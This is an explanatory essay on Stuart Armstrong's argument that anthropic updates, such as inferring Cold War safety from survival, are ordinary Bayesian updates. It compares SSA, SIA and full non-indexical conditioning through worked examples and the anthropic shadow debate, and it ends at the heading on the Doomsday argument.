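# Stuart Armstrong's "Anthropics is pretty normal" and the case that most anthropic updates are ordinary Bayesian updates

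## What the post claims and the dispute it entered

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists, or exists in a particular situation. Cosmologists use it when they ask why the physical constants permit life, and philosophers use it when they ask how long humanity will last. It also bears on whether we can learn anything about how dangerous the Cold War was from the fact that humanity came through it without a nuclear catastrophe. A common answer is that we can't, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to ask. Anyone who can ask will find that humanity survived, whether the danger was large or small.

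Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks this answer is wrong. He made his case on 17 January 2019 in "Anthropics is pretty normal", a post on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI. In an earlier post, "Anthropics made easy?", he had asked readers whether it is true or false that our survival is evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous. Armstrong's answer is "true". He had tried the question on seven people at or around EA Global, the conference of the effective altruism movement, and five of them got it wrong. He said he would have got it wrong himself a few months before. Seven people is a small sample, but extinction risk is a common topic among people at the conference, so one might have expected them to do better.

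In the 2019 post, Armstrong argues that the usual understanding of anthropic reasoning is mistaken and that the mistake has interesting causes. He claims that updating on anthropic evidence works the same way as updating on any other evidence, so our survival does suggest that the world is safer than we thought. He also claims that anthropic reasoning as a whole, not only the updating step, is easy and fairly ordinary in most cases, and that it doesn't require first defining a special class of "observers".

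For beginners he boils this down to a recipe:

1. Assume that the universe is medium-sized, Armstrong's term for a universe larger than the one we observe but still small enough that you should expect only one copy of yourself in it.
2. Check, or assume, that the problem involves no simulations and no duplicates, meaning other observers whose experiences you could not tell apart from your own from the inside.
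3. Start with a probability for each kind of universe you might be in, and update on the fact that you exist.
4. Update on whatever else you learn, remembering that your evidence is the fact that you saw something, and not merely that the thing exists.

Armstrong offers the method for most non-specialist work. He intentionally leaves out infinite universes and deliberate copying, the cases philosophers have argued about most.

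### Bayes' rule and three theories

The rule behind steps 3 and 4 is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a friend hands you a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. You toss it once and it lands heads. The likelihood of that result is 1/2 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one, so the odds that the coin is fair move from 1:1 to 1:2, and the probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

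The difficulty with anthropic evidence is deciding what to put into Bayes' rule. "I exist" might mean that some observer exists, that someone exactly like me exists, or that I in particular exist, and a hypothesis can give these statements very different probabilities. It is also unclear how to treat a hypothesis on which two people are in my position. Three theories offer answers to these questions.

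In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) proposed the self-sampling assumption, or SSA. The thesis is about how our evidence reaches us through a filter. If you fish with a net that lets through everything shorter than 20 cm, a catch of long fish tells you little about the shortest fish in the lake. Our own existence is a filter too, because every observation needs someone in a position to make it. Under SSA, you account for this by reasoning as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers, called your reference class, counting only those who actually exist. The physicist Richard Gott had suggested something close to this in 1993, but his wording implied a real lottery for places in the universe. Bostrom wanted a rule for assigning probabilities that didn't require such a lottery.

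SSA is hard to dispute in simple cases. Suppose the world consists of a prison with a hundred cells and one person in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. If you wake in one of them and know nothing more, you should be 90% confident that your cell is blue, and SSA gives that figure.

Bostrom also named the self-indication assumption (SIA), in order to reject it. He traced the idea to Dennis Dieks, who used something like it in 1992 against the Doomsday argument. (According to that argument, you would be a surprisingly early human if humanity had a vast future, so you should raise your estimate of the chance that humanity ends soon.) Under SIA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all possible observers, which gives more weight to worlds containing more observers who could be you. Authors use the name differently. For Bostrom, SIA is an extra assumption that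 can be added to SSA. The definition above follows Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), which notes that it corresponds to Bostrom's two assumptions combined and that most people in the debate now use the name this way.

The statistician Radford Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning, or FNC, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He thought both assumptions ad hoc and wanted to do without them. His rule is to condition on everything you know, including every memory, but to express it without words like "I" or "here". You therefore update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories and experiences exists. Most of those memories will be irrelevant to any given question, and including them won't change the answer. A forecaster can ignore her kindergarten teacher's name, for example, but her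 forecast will be the same if she takes it into account.

Neal also gives formulas for updating under SSA and SIA. Let C be the number of observers in your reference class if a hypothesis is true, and D the number of those observers who have the same evidence as you. Under SSA, you multiply the hypothesis's prior by D/C, the share of the class that has your evidence. Under SIA, the size of the class cancels out and you multiply the prior by D alone, so the choice of class doesn't matter as long as it includes everyone who could have your evidence.

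### One person or two

Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in separate but identical rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in such a room, knowing only this setup. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, if the reference class contains only the people in the experiment, it has one person on heads and two on tails. Everyone in the class has your evidence either way, so D/C is 1 in both cases and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. SIA weights heads by 1 and tails by 2, which turns even odds into odds of 1:2 and gives heads a probability of 1/3. Equivalently, you might be any of three people, each with the same chance of existing, and only one of them lives in a heads world.

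The condition "with only the people in the experiment in the reference class" affects SSA's answer, as a variant in Bostrom's thesis shows. (His coin has heads and tails the other way round.) The person created on heads has a black beard. Of the two created on tails, one has a black beard and the other a red one. You see in a mirror that your beard is black. With all the people in the class, SSA now gives heads 2/3, because everyone has a black beard on heads but only half of the people do on tails. If a stone replaces the red-bearded man in the second room, heads goes back to 1/2, because a stone isn't an observer and so isn't in the class. Yet nothing about you or your room has changed. Bostrom asked whether a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal would belong in the class and left the question open at that stage. The question doesn't arise for SIA, which gives heads 1/2 with either the man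 or the stone because exactly one black-bearded person exists whichever way the coin lands.

FNC behaves more oddly in the original, beardless example. At the moment of waking, someone with exactly your experiences is certain to exist on heads and on tails alike, so heads keeps its 1/2. But suppose that each person then watches a string of n random bits, independently of anyone else. Two people have two chances of producing the particular string that you saw, and the probability of heads becomes

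1 / (3 − 2⁻ⁿ)

The probability is 1/2 before any bits appear, 0.4 after one, and within about 0.0001 of 1/3 after ten. Armstrong argues in *Anthropic probabilities* that, in general, the answer under FNC depends on how many random bits you have seen when you ask. Neal arrives at 1/3 because in any realistic version the two people's experiences would soon differ in some detail.

The puzzle is a form of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga brought to wide attention among philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). In his version, researchers put you to sleep for two days and wake you once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. After each waking, they give you a drug that makes you forget it. When you wake, what probability should you give to heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, arguing that you knew all along that you would wake and so have learned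 nothing. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only about a third of all the wakings would follow heads.

Elga was a thirder, and David Lewis answered him from the halfer side in 2001. Armstrong noted in his 2011 paper that counting frequencies doesn't settle the matter, because counting the wakings at which Beauty guesses right favors the thirders, while counting the runs of the experiment in which she guesses right favors the halfers.

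Both camps also face objections beyond the Sleeping Beauty problem. SSA leads to the Doomsday argument unless one chooses the reference class carefully, and Neal objects that such a choice reflects no belief about the world. Bostrom objects to SIA with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run the experiment that would decide between the theories, the philosopher tells them not to bother, since the one with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely.

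Opinion had settled into these two camps by the time of Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2006), which argued that both were wrong. The split was close to two decades old when Armstrong wrote in 2019, and it has continued since. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 against a thirder view that it calls dominant.

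Armstrong had long stayed out of this dispute, holding that there are no anthropic probabilities and that only the question of how to act has an answer. He abandoned that view in *Anthropic probabilities*, shortly before the 2019 post, which treats anthropic probabilities as usable and mostly easy.

The title "Anthropics is pretty normal" covers both the claim that the update is normal and the separate claim that the rival theories start from nearly the same probabilities when there are no duplicates. In the coin example, the update is normal even though the starting probabilities differ. Room one is occupied however the coin lands, and room two is occupied only on tails. You wake, and then you learn that you are in room one. That was certain on heads and had a probability of 1/2 on tails, so the odds in favor of heads double. A halfer moves from 1:1 to 2:1 and ends up at 2/3, while a thirder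 moves from 1:2 to 1:1 and ends up at 1/2. They use the same rule and the same likelihoods, and still disagree because they started with different odds.

Armstrong later devoted a short follow-up to this division, *Anthropics over-simplified*, published in March 2020, whose subtitle places anthropics in the priors and not in the updates. Where to draw the line between the two is partly a matter of convention. Bostrom writes SIA as an update on the fact that "I am an observer", while Neal builds the same factor into the prior, and both get the same final probability. But the two theses need separate defenses. A halfer and a thirder can both accept that surviving the Cold War is ordinary evidence about its dangers without resolving their disagreement about the coin. To show that their starting probabilities nearly agree, Armstrong has to rule out worlds with a second copy of you, which the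 coin example includes by design. He also has to keep the reference class for SSA narrow, as the example of the man with the red beard shows.

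## Why survival counts as ordinary evidence

Anyone who discusses the Cold War today will find that humanity survived it. Armstrong writes this as P(survival | conversation) = 1, and the probability is 1 whether the Cold War was safe or dangerous. Some of the people he disagrees with conclude that our survival is no evidence of which it was. Others allow a small update, well below what Bayes' rule would normally give.

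In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong says the error comes from confusing two probabilities. The true sentence is about the probability that we survived, given that we are talking about it, which is 1. The question was about the probability that the Cold War was safe, given that we survived, and the first probability doesn't determine this.

In the 2019 post, Armstrong applies the same reasoning to a lottery. Suppose we bought a ticket and lost. Had we won, no losing version of us would exist to notice the loss, so by this reasoning our loss can't teach us anything about the odds of winning. That is wrong, since someone who loses every week for years has good reason to think that wins are rare. You could object that a lottery winner is still alive to observe something, while the victim of a nuclear war isn't. Armstrong doesn't argue this difference away, because people can always find some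 difference. He asks whether the original argument holds up once someone writes out the probabilities.

It doesn't. Suppose that the world is either safe or dangerous, meaning that the risk of catastrophe is low or high. By Bayes' rule,

P(safe | survived) = P(survived | safe) × P(safe) / P(survived)

If survival teaches us nothing, the left-hand side is just P(safe). Dividing both sides by P(safe) then gives

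P(survived | safe) = P(survived)

The same steps for the dangerous world give P(survived | dangerous) = P(survived). Survival would then be equally likely in both worlds, which contradicts the assumption that one is more dangerous.

Updating on survival by less than Bayes' rule requires is also a mistake. Suppose the two worlds start out equally likely, and the chance of survival is 75% in the safe one and 25% in the dangerous one. Survival then raises the probability of the safe world to 75%. Someone who accepts these chances but stops at 60% has moved the odds only from 1:1 to 3:2. That would be right if survival were one and a half times as likely in the safe world, but they have accepted that it is three times as likely.

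Survival has to enter the calculation once, either as an update or as part of the prior. The one way to avoid updating on it is to treat it as background knowledge we had from the start, but then our prior should already lean toward safety. A commenter on *Anthropics made easy?* thought that treating survival as background knowledge explained much of the disagreement, because people who already know they survived won't change their estimate if you ask them to update on it again. In the commenter's example, a game show flips a coin to decide whether contestants face a challenge that half of them get through or one that only a third get through. With six people in each challenge, we'd expect three survivors from the easier one and two from the harder one. A survivor who never saw the coin should therefore assign a probability of 3/5 to having faced the easier challenge, even though every survivor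 knows that they survived.

### A cake, a coin and a bunker

Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, blames the Sleeping Beauty problem for the idea that anthropic reasoning requires elaborate set-ups full of duplicates. One of his examples uses only a coin and a cake. The coin is equally likely to be fair, to land heads 3/4 of the time, or to land tails 3/4 of the time. Someone tosses it and covers it. You eat a slice of cake, uncover the coin and see tails.

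The heads-biased coin had a 1/4 chance of landing tails, the fair coin 1/2 and the tails-biased coin 3/4, so the odds among the three are now 1:2:3 and their probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Weighting each coin's chance of tails by its new probability gives 1/24 + 4/24 + 9/24, so the next toss lands tails with probability 7/12.

Then you find out that the cake would have contained poison if the coin had landed heads, and that you would have died without ever seeing the coin. Armstrong can't see why this should change anything. In principle, one could run the experiment. Suppose 1,200 people take part, 400 with each kind of coin. About 100, 200 and 300 of them get tails, so about 600 live. When the survivors toss their coins again, about 350 get tails, or 7/12. A survivor who didn't update on having survived would still think the three coins equally likely and would predict 1/2.

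If you know about the poison, you can infer from surviving the cake that the coin landed tails, without looking at the coin. Armstrong also considers a version in which an experimenter creates you only if the coin lands tails. Noticing that you exist then gives you the same odds for the next toss.

His Cold War example has the same structure. You go into a bunker in 1956, unsure whether the Cold War is stable, with a 25% chance of nuclear war, or unstable, with a 75% chance. You come out in 2020 and find that there was no war. The chance of that was 75% if the Cold War was stable and 25% if it wasn't, so the odds shift by 3:1 toward stability. This shift is hard to dispute because you could have come out to find ruins. Giving the same answer for people without a bunker is controversial, and the cake example tests that step better because heads would have killed you. Armstrong says that the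 3:1 shift holds under every anthropic theory, though that claim needs some care with SSA.

None of this shows that the Cold War was safe, since someone who began at 9:1 in favor of instability would still be at 3:1 afterward. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) starts with an estimated 1% yearly chance of nuclear war and asks how much 62 years without one should change that estimate. It falls to about 0.64% with a broad prior but barely changes with a narrow one.

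Commenters on the 2019 post asked what "we survived" means, and one suggested that it means "at least one observer similar to us survived". Suppose there are 20 planets with people like us, each with the survival chances from the bunker example. The probability that at least one planet survives is practically 100% if the world is stable and still 99.7% if it is unstable, so learning that someone survived would barely change the probability that the world is stable.

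Armstrong replied that "we" means the actual people now thinking about the argument and about past risks. This is the better reading because we know that this planet survived, and using only the vaguer fact that somebody somewhere survived discards evidence. "We" is also easy to identify for the Cold War, since many people alive today were alive before the danger passed. The commenter accepted the answer and concluded that there was reason to be more optimistic overall.

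### What the evidence is

Armstrong accepts that selection effects exist. Most hedge funds you can see are successful, but many unsuccessful ones have gone bankrupt and dropped out of sight. If you conclude that most hedge funds succeed, you have updated on the wrong thing. You learned only that most of the funds still visible are successful, which is about what you'd expect even if most funds fail.

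Life on Earth is evidence for theories that made life here probable, even if they make it rare elsewhere, so we make the same mistake if we conclude from it that the universe is full of life. Armstrong compares three theories. The first gives life the same chance on every planet, say 10%. The second gives it a 20% chance on Earth-like planets and a lower one elsewhere, and the third gives it a 40% chance on Earth and almost none anywhere else. The ratios are Armstrong's, but the percentages are only illustrative. Our existence multiplies the relative odds of these theories by 1, 2 and 4, so it favors the third, in which the universe is almost empty, over the first, in which life is common.

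### The anthropic shadow

The case against Armstrong is strongest for catastrophes that nobody could have lived to record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, responded to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth, or even trigger a vacuum collapse that would spread through space at the speed of light. They think the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives us a false sense of security about how rare such catastrophes are. Even if catastrophes sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a region that had been lucky so far, so their past would look safe even though they would probably be wiped out soon.

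They didn't want to rely on our survival, so they used the age of the Earth, which this filter couldn't distort. Our planet formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilization were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. From Earth's late formation, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

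Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists often estimate how frequent these are from traces on Earth. But we could not find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that hit within the last million years, because we would not exist if it had hit. The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that we couldn't have observed. They argue that we will underestimate the danger if we extend the observed record into it.

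To show how large the error might be, they take a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, about 74,000 years ago. Let P be the chance of such an eruption in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that we exist, the probability that there was an eruption in that period is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times higher, a ratio that Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they say in the 2010 paper that we should have no confidence at all in estimates based on history for events that nobody could survive. Ćirković (2007) had published the same calculation in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, with an appealing explanation of the bias. A huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but we can't expect to find traces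 of one from yesterday, because it would have prevented us from being here today.

### Two effects that cancel

The calculation is correct, but Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it answers a different question from the one we care about. Suppose 20 planets each go through one period with Toba-like odds. Ten have no eruption and ten have one, and people survive on only one of those ten. That leaves survivors on eleven planets, one of which has an eruption in its record. Someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 should therefore expect the survivors' records to show eruptions in only 1/11 of periods.

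But geologists have the record and want to know the chance. Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods, and compare the hypothesis that the chance per period is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11. If we take survival for granted, the record favors 1/2 by about 4:1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But the probability of surviving all eleven periods is about 0.14% if the chance is 1/2 and 39% if it is 1/11, so survival favors 1/11 by about 280:1. Together, the record and survival favor 1/11 by about 72:1, exactly the ratio you would get from one head in eleven tosses of a coin of unknown bias.

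This holds whatever the numbers are. Given the number of eruptions, the probability that none was fatal is Q raised to that power, which doesn't depend on P. So once you know the count, you learn nothing more about P from having survived. Thomas compares the mistake to neglecting a base rate, as when a doctor reads a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

The distinction also explains the result of a simulation of 100,000 toy worlds posted on LessWrong. In one version, average observers put the chance of the worst survivable disasters at about half its true value. The post presents this as a warning about our own estimates, but the simulation, like the 5.5 calculation, fixes the true rates and calculates what survivors will see.

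Events that nobody survives need no special treatment either. The record will contain none of them, and a frequency of zero almost certainly underestimates their probability. But the same is true of heads when a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which is evidence that heads is very unlikely but doesn't show that it is impossible.

Bostrom's thesis describes a fishing net that catches only long fish, and Thomas answers with a similar case. If you seek out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little evidence about the diet, because you would have found some centenarians anyway. If you choose ten young people at random and all of them reach 100, that is impressive evidence. You end up with ten centenarians in both cases, but whether their long lives are evidence depends on how you chose them. So knowing that a record contains only survivors isn't enough to determine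 whether their survival is evidence.

To test which case is ours, Armstrong imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill has watched Earth's history and could have seen life there end, whereas Jack couldn't have. If the anthropic shadow mattered, they should reach different conclusions about eruptions. But both know the same history, and both know that Jack and Jill exist. Jack's only extra knowledge is "I am Jack". Given everything they both know, he was as likely to be Jack as Jill whatever the chance of eruptions, so this fact can't change his estimate.

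This shows that Jack should agree with Jill. To show that Jill should reason as she would about a coin, Thomas also needs the premise that if you know an event has a certain chance, you should give it that probability. He expects people to dispute this. Nobody objects to it for an ordinary coin, but an eruption can affect how many people will ever live. Suppose you knew everything about the world except which person you were, and then learned that you were Jill. You had a 1/10 chance of being her in a world of 10 people and a 1/100 chance in a world of 100, so learning this favors the smaller world by 10:1. Small worlds tend to be the ones where an eruption ended life early, so if your probabilities matched the known chances before you learned who you were, they generally can't match them afterward.

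Thomas matches them afterward, and doesn't let ordinary reasoning about chances depend on what someone with no idea who or where they are should think. This choice is sensible, because otherwise the right estimate for a coin could depend on how many people are born because of the toss. But some theories of anthropic probability reject it.

Rejecting the premise isn't enough to restore the anthropic shadow. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which appeared before Thomas's paper, Toby Crisford found that the effect returned only with very many inhabited planets and a reference class restricted to observers at the same point in their planet's history. With broader classes he got something closer to the Doomsday argument. In the comments on a 2024 forum post by Eli Rose, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Trammell argued that to learn nothing from survival, you would have to reason as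 if someone first picked a time for you and then picked a world with people alive at that time. Trammell didn't think anyone endorsed this principle. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the 2010 paper never mentions reference classes, so it can hardly contain an argument for the unusual one it would need.

Crisford also offers a test that doesn't depend on any of these theories. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You point it at your own head, pull the trigger and live. You must then play again, with either the same gun or the other one. People who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of living through both rounds, while people who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Yet someone who thinks survival taught them nothing has no reason to keep the gun. Jonas Moss, who had defended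 conditioning on survival from the start, conceded in the comments that it looks incoherent to treat your existence as certain when you learn and as uncertain when you act.

### Diverging roads

A longer defense of normal updating, published on LessWrong in 2026, uses the example of a walk through a wood. You take one of two roads and come out safely, and a friend then tells you that one of the roads may have had a booby trap on it. Suppose there was a 50% chance that someone had set a trap on a randomly chosen road. You would have come through unharmed three-quarters of the time, and in a third of those cases there was a trap on the other road. The probability that there was a trap therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

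You would say the same if the danger had been a roadblock, or if someone had painted one of the roads bright pink. The fact that the trap would have killed you doesn't change this. Suppose you set out at 8:00 and would reach any trap at 10:00, and that the trap doesn't kill instantly. At 10:00 the unlucky version of you is still alive and knows what is happening, so both the unlucky and the lucky version can update in the ordinary way, as they would with the roadblock or the paint. When you leave the wood at noon, you have learned nothing more about the roads, so you have no reason to undo the update.

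The argument is convincing for slow deaths. Extending it to instant deaths requires assuming that how your other self would have died makes no difference to what you should believe now. Armstrong defends this assumption by describing what would follow if it were false. Your estimate of the danger would depend on whether the trap had been visible from the last bend, or on how long neurons keep working in an explosion. If the trap took five days to kill, you might reason normally for five days and then suddenly change your mind.

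These consequences are absurd but not contradictory. Someone could accept the odd results at the boundary and still insist that what matters is whether anyone was there to receive the bad news. The assumption is also close to what the argument is trying to prove, though it has independent support from the cake and from Crisford's guns, where it doesn't matter how quickly the victims die.

Armstrong extends the argument to people who weren't yet born. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov prevented his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. If it had been fired, some people would still have been alive the next day and known that a war had begun. They would have updated normally, so their real counterparts should too. Younger people can then appeal to Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two rational people with the same prior can't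 knowingly disagree. The same reasoning can link each generation to the one before it, back to the first creature able to reason.

The post can't treat the origin of life in the same way, because if life had never begun, nobody would exist to find that out. It instead imagines a machine in orbit watching the early Earth, and then just a recording that someone might one day recover. Both give the argument much weaker support than a person who really would have been alive on 28 October 1962. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes how the old disagreement continues over whether the existence of life is evidence at all or something to condition on from the beginning, and its own argument depends on treating life as evidence.

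## When the rival theories give the same answer

Halfers and thirders can agree that survival is ordinary evidence but still start with different odds. Armstrong claims that this disagreement almost disappears when nobody has a duplicate, so he first has to show that we shouldn't expect to have one.

### Medium-sized universes

The Hubble volume, a ball around us about 14 billion light-years in radius, contains about 10⁷⁹ cubic meters, or roughly 2²⁶³. (The whole observable universe is about 30 times larger, which hardly affects what follows.) In this thought experiment, every cubic meter contains one person. They all start out identical, and then each takes in 50 bits of information a second (Armstrong's figure for a human brain), independently of everyone else.

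Each bit halves the number of people who still match you. After 263 bits, or about five seconds, you should expect about one other match, and each further second divides that number by about 10¹⁵. Ruling out a match between any two people takes about 525 bits, or a little over ten seconds, because there are about 2⁵²⁵ pairs.

Real people are far more spread out than this and have had decades to diverge. Armstrong puts the information a brain processes in a lifetime at 2.2 billion bits, but that is the number of seconds in 70 years, so at 50 bits a second the total is about 110 billion bits. Much of this information is redundant, but a universe vastly larger than ours could still count as medium-sized.

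Neal had proposed the same restriction in 2006. He assumed that each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stores one useful bit, so the number of possible sets of memories has about 30 billion digits. His generous estimate of the number of observers in the observable universe, 10⁴², has only 43 digits.

A commenter on the 2019 post objected that people forget most of what distinguishes them, so there should be many more duplicates than Armstrong's calculation suggests. The correction is fair but small, because someone who retained only a millionth of those 110 billion bits would still have 110,000, and a few hundred are enough to make a person unique in the observable universe.

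The same commenter pointed out that SSA isn't local. It applies to everyone in the reference class, however far away they are, so if the universe is infinite, a better approximation would be one large enough to contain duplicates. Armstrong replied that his approximation is good enough for most purposes. He uses it because probability theory has trouble with infinities, and people in most fields ignore them and carry on with their local problem.

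### Why the theories converge

Let q be the probability that someone with exactly your experiences exists if some hypothesis about the universe is true. Under each theory, you multiply the hypothesis's prior by a certain factor.

- Under FNC, the factor is q by definition.
- Under SIA, the factor is the expected number of people with exactly your experiences. In a medium-sized universe there is at most one such person, so the expected number is also q.
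- Under SSA with the narrowest reference class, the class contains only people you couldn't tell apart from yourself. They all have your evidence, so your evidence is certain wherever the class has any members. You can rule out universes where it has none, and this again leaves a factor of q.

All three therefore amount to an ordinary update on "I exist". The agreement is approximate because there is always some small chance of a second copy. If copies arise independently and you expect m of them, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, which is smaller than m by a fraction of about m/2. When m is one in a million, the factors for SIA and FNC differ by one part in two million.

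The theories converge on SIA's answer. A halfer who uses the narrowest reference class therefore becomes a thirder about the coin toss that creates one person or two, as soon as the two people's experiences differ.

None of this requires a definition of "observer". Neal shows why that helps with the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans, so if you count every intelligent being, SIA multiplies the odds of this theory by 10²¹. You then divide by the same number, because if it were true you would be very unlikely to be a human. Under FNC you can skip both steps, since the intelligence of bacteria has no effect on whether someone with your memories exists.

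### Wide reference classes

The argument doesn't cover SSA with a wider reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. With such a class, the factor shrinks as the rest of the class grows, even if nobody else in it is anything like you.

With a wide reference class, SSA sometimes gives almost the same answer as SIA. Suppose that 1,000 other people exist however the coin lands, and that you include them in the class. People in your position are 1/1,001 of the class on heads and 2/1,002 on tails, so SSA puts the probability of heads at 0.3336, compared with SIA's 1/3. The two answers can differ much more when the hypotheses imply very different totals for the class.

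Armstrong argues against wide reference classes in *The questions and classes of SSA*. He accepts that if all you know is that you belong to some group, you should expect to be typical of it. If you are one of 100 people in rooms numbered 0 to 99, you should be 75% confident that your number is below 75, even if the others are robots or rocks. But you always know more about yourself than that you are human, so this reasoning applies only to a group of beings with exactly your experiences. Armstrong thinks wider groups belong to ethics and decision theory, where we ask whose preferences matter or who will make the same choice as us.

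This is a reason to prefer the narrowest class, but it doesn't refute the wider ones. People who use a wide class can start from only the fact that they are human and then condition on everything else they know.

Bostrom wanted a wider reference class because he thought the narrowest one would make cosmology impossible. In a large enough universe, black holes would by chance emit brains in every possible state, including some with false memories of scientific measurements. One theory might imply that nearly everyone measures the physical constants at the values we have found, and a rival that only a few deluded brains "find" these values. Someone is certain to have our evidence on either theory, so with the narrowest class our measurements can't favor one over the other. With a class that includes the other observers, they strongly favor the first theory. Bostrom also rejected the widest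 class because it gives absurd results elsewhere, and he left open which class between the two extremes is right.

Neal answers that the problem disappears in a universe without duplicates. He thinks any scientific observation has at least a one in a billion chance of being wrong. There are probably more than a billion inhabited planets, so someone has probably been badly misled. But you are updating on the fact that someone with all your other memories got a certain reading, not just that someone got it. A person with both that reading and those memories is much more likely to exist if the reading is correct.

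Bostrom's objection applies only in a universe large enough to contain duplicates, so Armstrong's case for the narrowest class depends on his restriction to medium-sized universes.

### One planet, two planets and many

Armstrong's rule that the theories differ only in their priors isn't quite right for SSA with a wide class, as the bunker example shows.

Suppose Earth is the only inhabited planet. One generation lives before the danger, and if there is no war, a second generation of equal size lives after it. The reference class is everyone who ever lives. As before, the chance of war is 25% if the world is stable and 75% if it is unstable, and stable and unstable worlds are equally likely.

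The first generation is the whole class if there is a war and half of it if there isn't. Its expected share is 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 in the stable world and 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 in the unstable one, so its members should put the odds of stable to unstable at 5:7. The second generation's expected share is 3/8 in the stable world and 1/8 in the unstable one, so its members should put the odds at 3:1.

Under SIA, the odds are 1:1 for the first generation and 3:1 for the second. SSA also gives 3:1 for the second generation, so the theories agree about what we should believe now, but the odds change by a factor of 4.2 under SSA and only 3 under SIA. Under SSA, the first generation leans toward a short history because it would then be a larger share of everyone. The second generation knows that history wasn't that short, so it drops this extra pessimism and also updates on survival.

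The economist Philip Trammell worked through a similar case and then added a second planet. In his version, each planet faces either a 50% risk of extinction after the first period or no risk. The table gives the probability that the world is the risky one, with a row added for a very large number of planets.

| Inhabited planets | SIA, before and after survival | SSA, before and after survival |
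|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2, then 1/3 | 3/5, then 1/3 |
| Two | 1/2, then 1/3 | 17/29, then 7/19 |
| Very many | 1/2, then 1/3 | 4/7, then 2/5 |

(Trammell gives 5/8 for two planets before survival, but the fractions in his formula add up to 17/29.)

With two planets, SSA and SIA still disagree after people learn they survived. In the risky world, the other planet may not have survived, which would leave a smaller population, and SSA favors smaller populations.

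Armstrong's rule does better as the number of planets grows. With very many planets, the odds of the risky world halve under both theories, from 4:3 to 2:3 under SSA and from 1:1 to 1:2 under SIA, so the answers differ only because the starting odds did. With one planet, the theories gave the same answer but made different updates. If SSA uses the narrowest reference class, its answers and updates both match SIA's, whether there is one planet or very many, as long as nobody has a duplicate.

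### Three priors over a trillion planets

People often describe SIA as a bias toward large populations. In his 2026 post, Armstrong replies that this depends on the prior and illustrates the point with three priors for a galaxy or universe of a trillion planets.

Suppose first that there are a trillion planets, and that life is equally likely to exist on all of them or on just one, which could be any of them. The chance of finding yourself on a particular planet is 100% if life is everywhere and one in a trillion if life is on only one planet. Updating on finding yourself there raises the expected number of inhabited planets from about half a trillion to about a trillion.

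Suppose instead that each planet has an independent 50% chance of life. Your existence shows that your own planet is inhabited but is no evidence about the others, so the expected number of inhabited planets rises from half a trillion to half a trillion plus one half.

Armstrong's last prior gives equal weight to two theories. Under the first, life is moderately likely everywhere, and there should be 100 billion inhabited worlds. Under the second, life is about nine times as likely on planets like ours, with oxygen and water, but almost impossible elsewhere, and there should be only a million. Our existence favors the second theory by about 9:1, so the expected number of inhabited worlds drops from about 50 billion to about 10 billion.

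Armstrong is suspicious of the prior on which life is either everywhere or on one planet. "Life is everywhere" is a single possibility, while "life is on one planet" covers a trillion, so an even split makes the first far more probable than any one of the others. Such a split can still be reasonable if we don't know how easily chemistry produces life, because that affects every planet at once. Armstrong accepts that such correlations exist and recommends including priors between the two extremes. SIA can therefore still make theories with many observers much more probable, but how much more depends on what we believe about the causes of life.

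### The Doomsday argument

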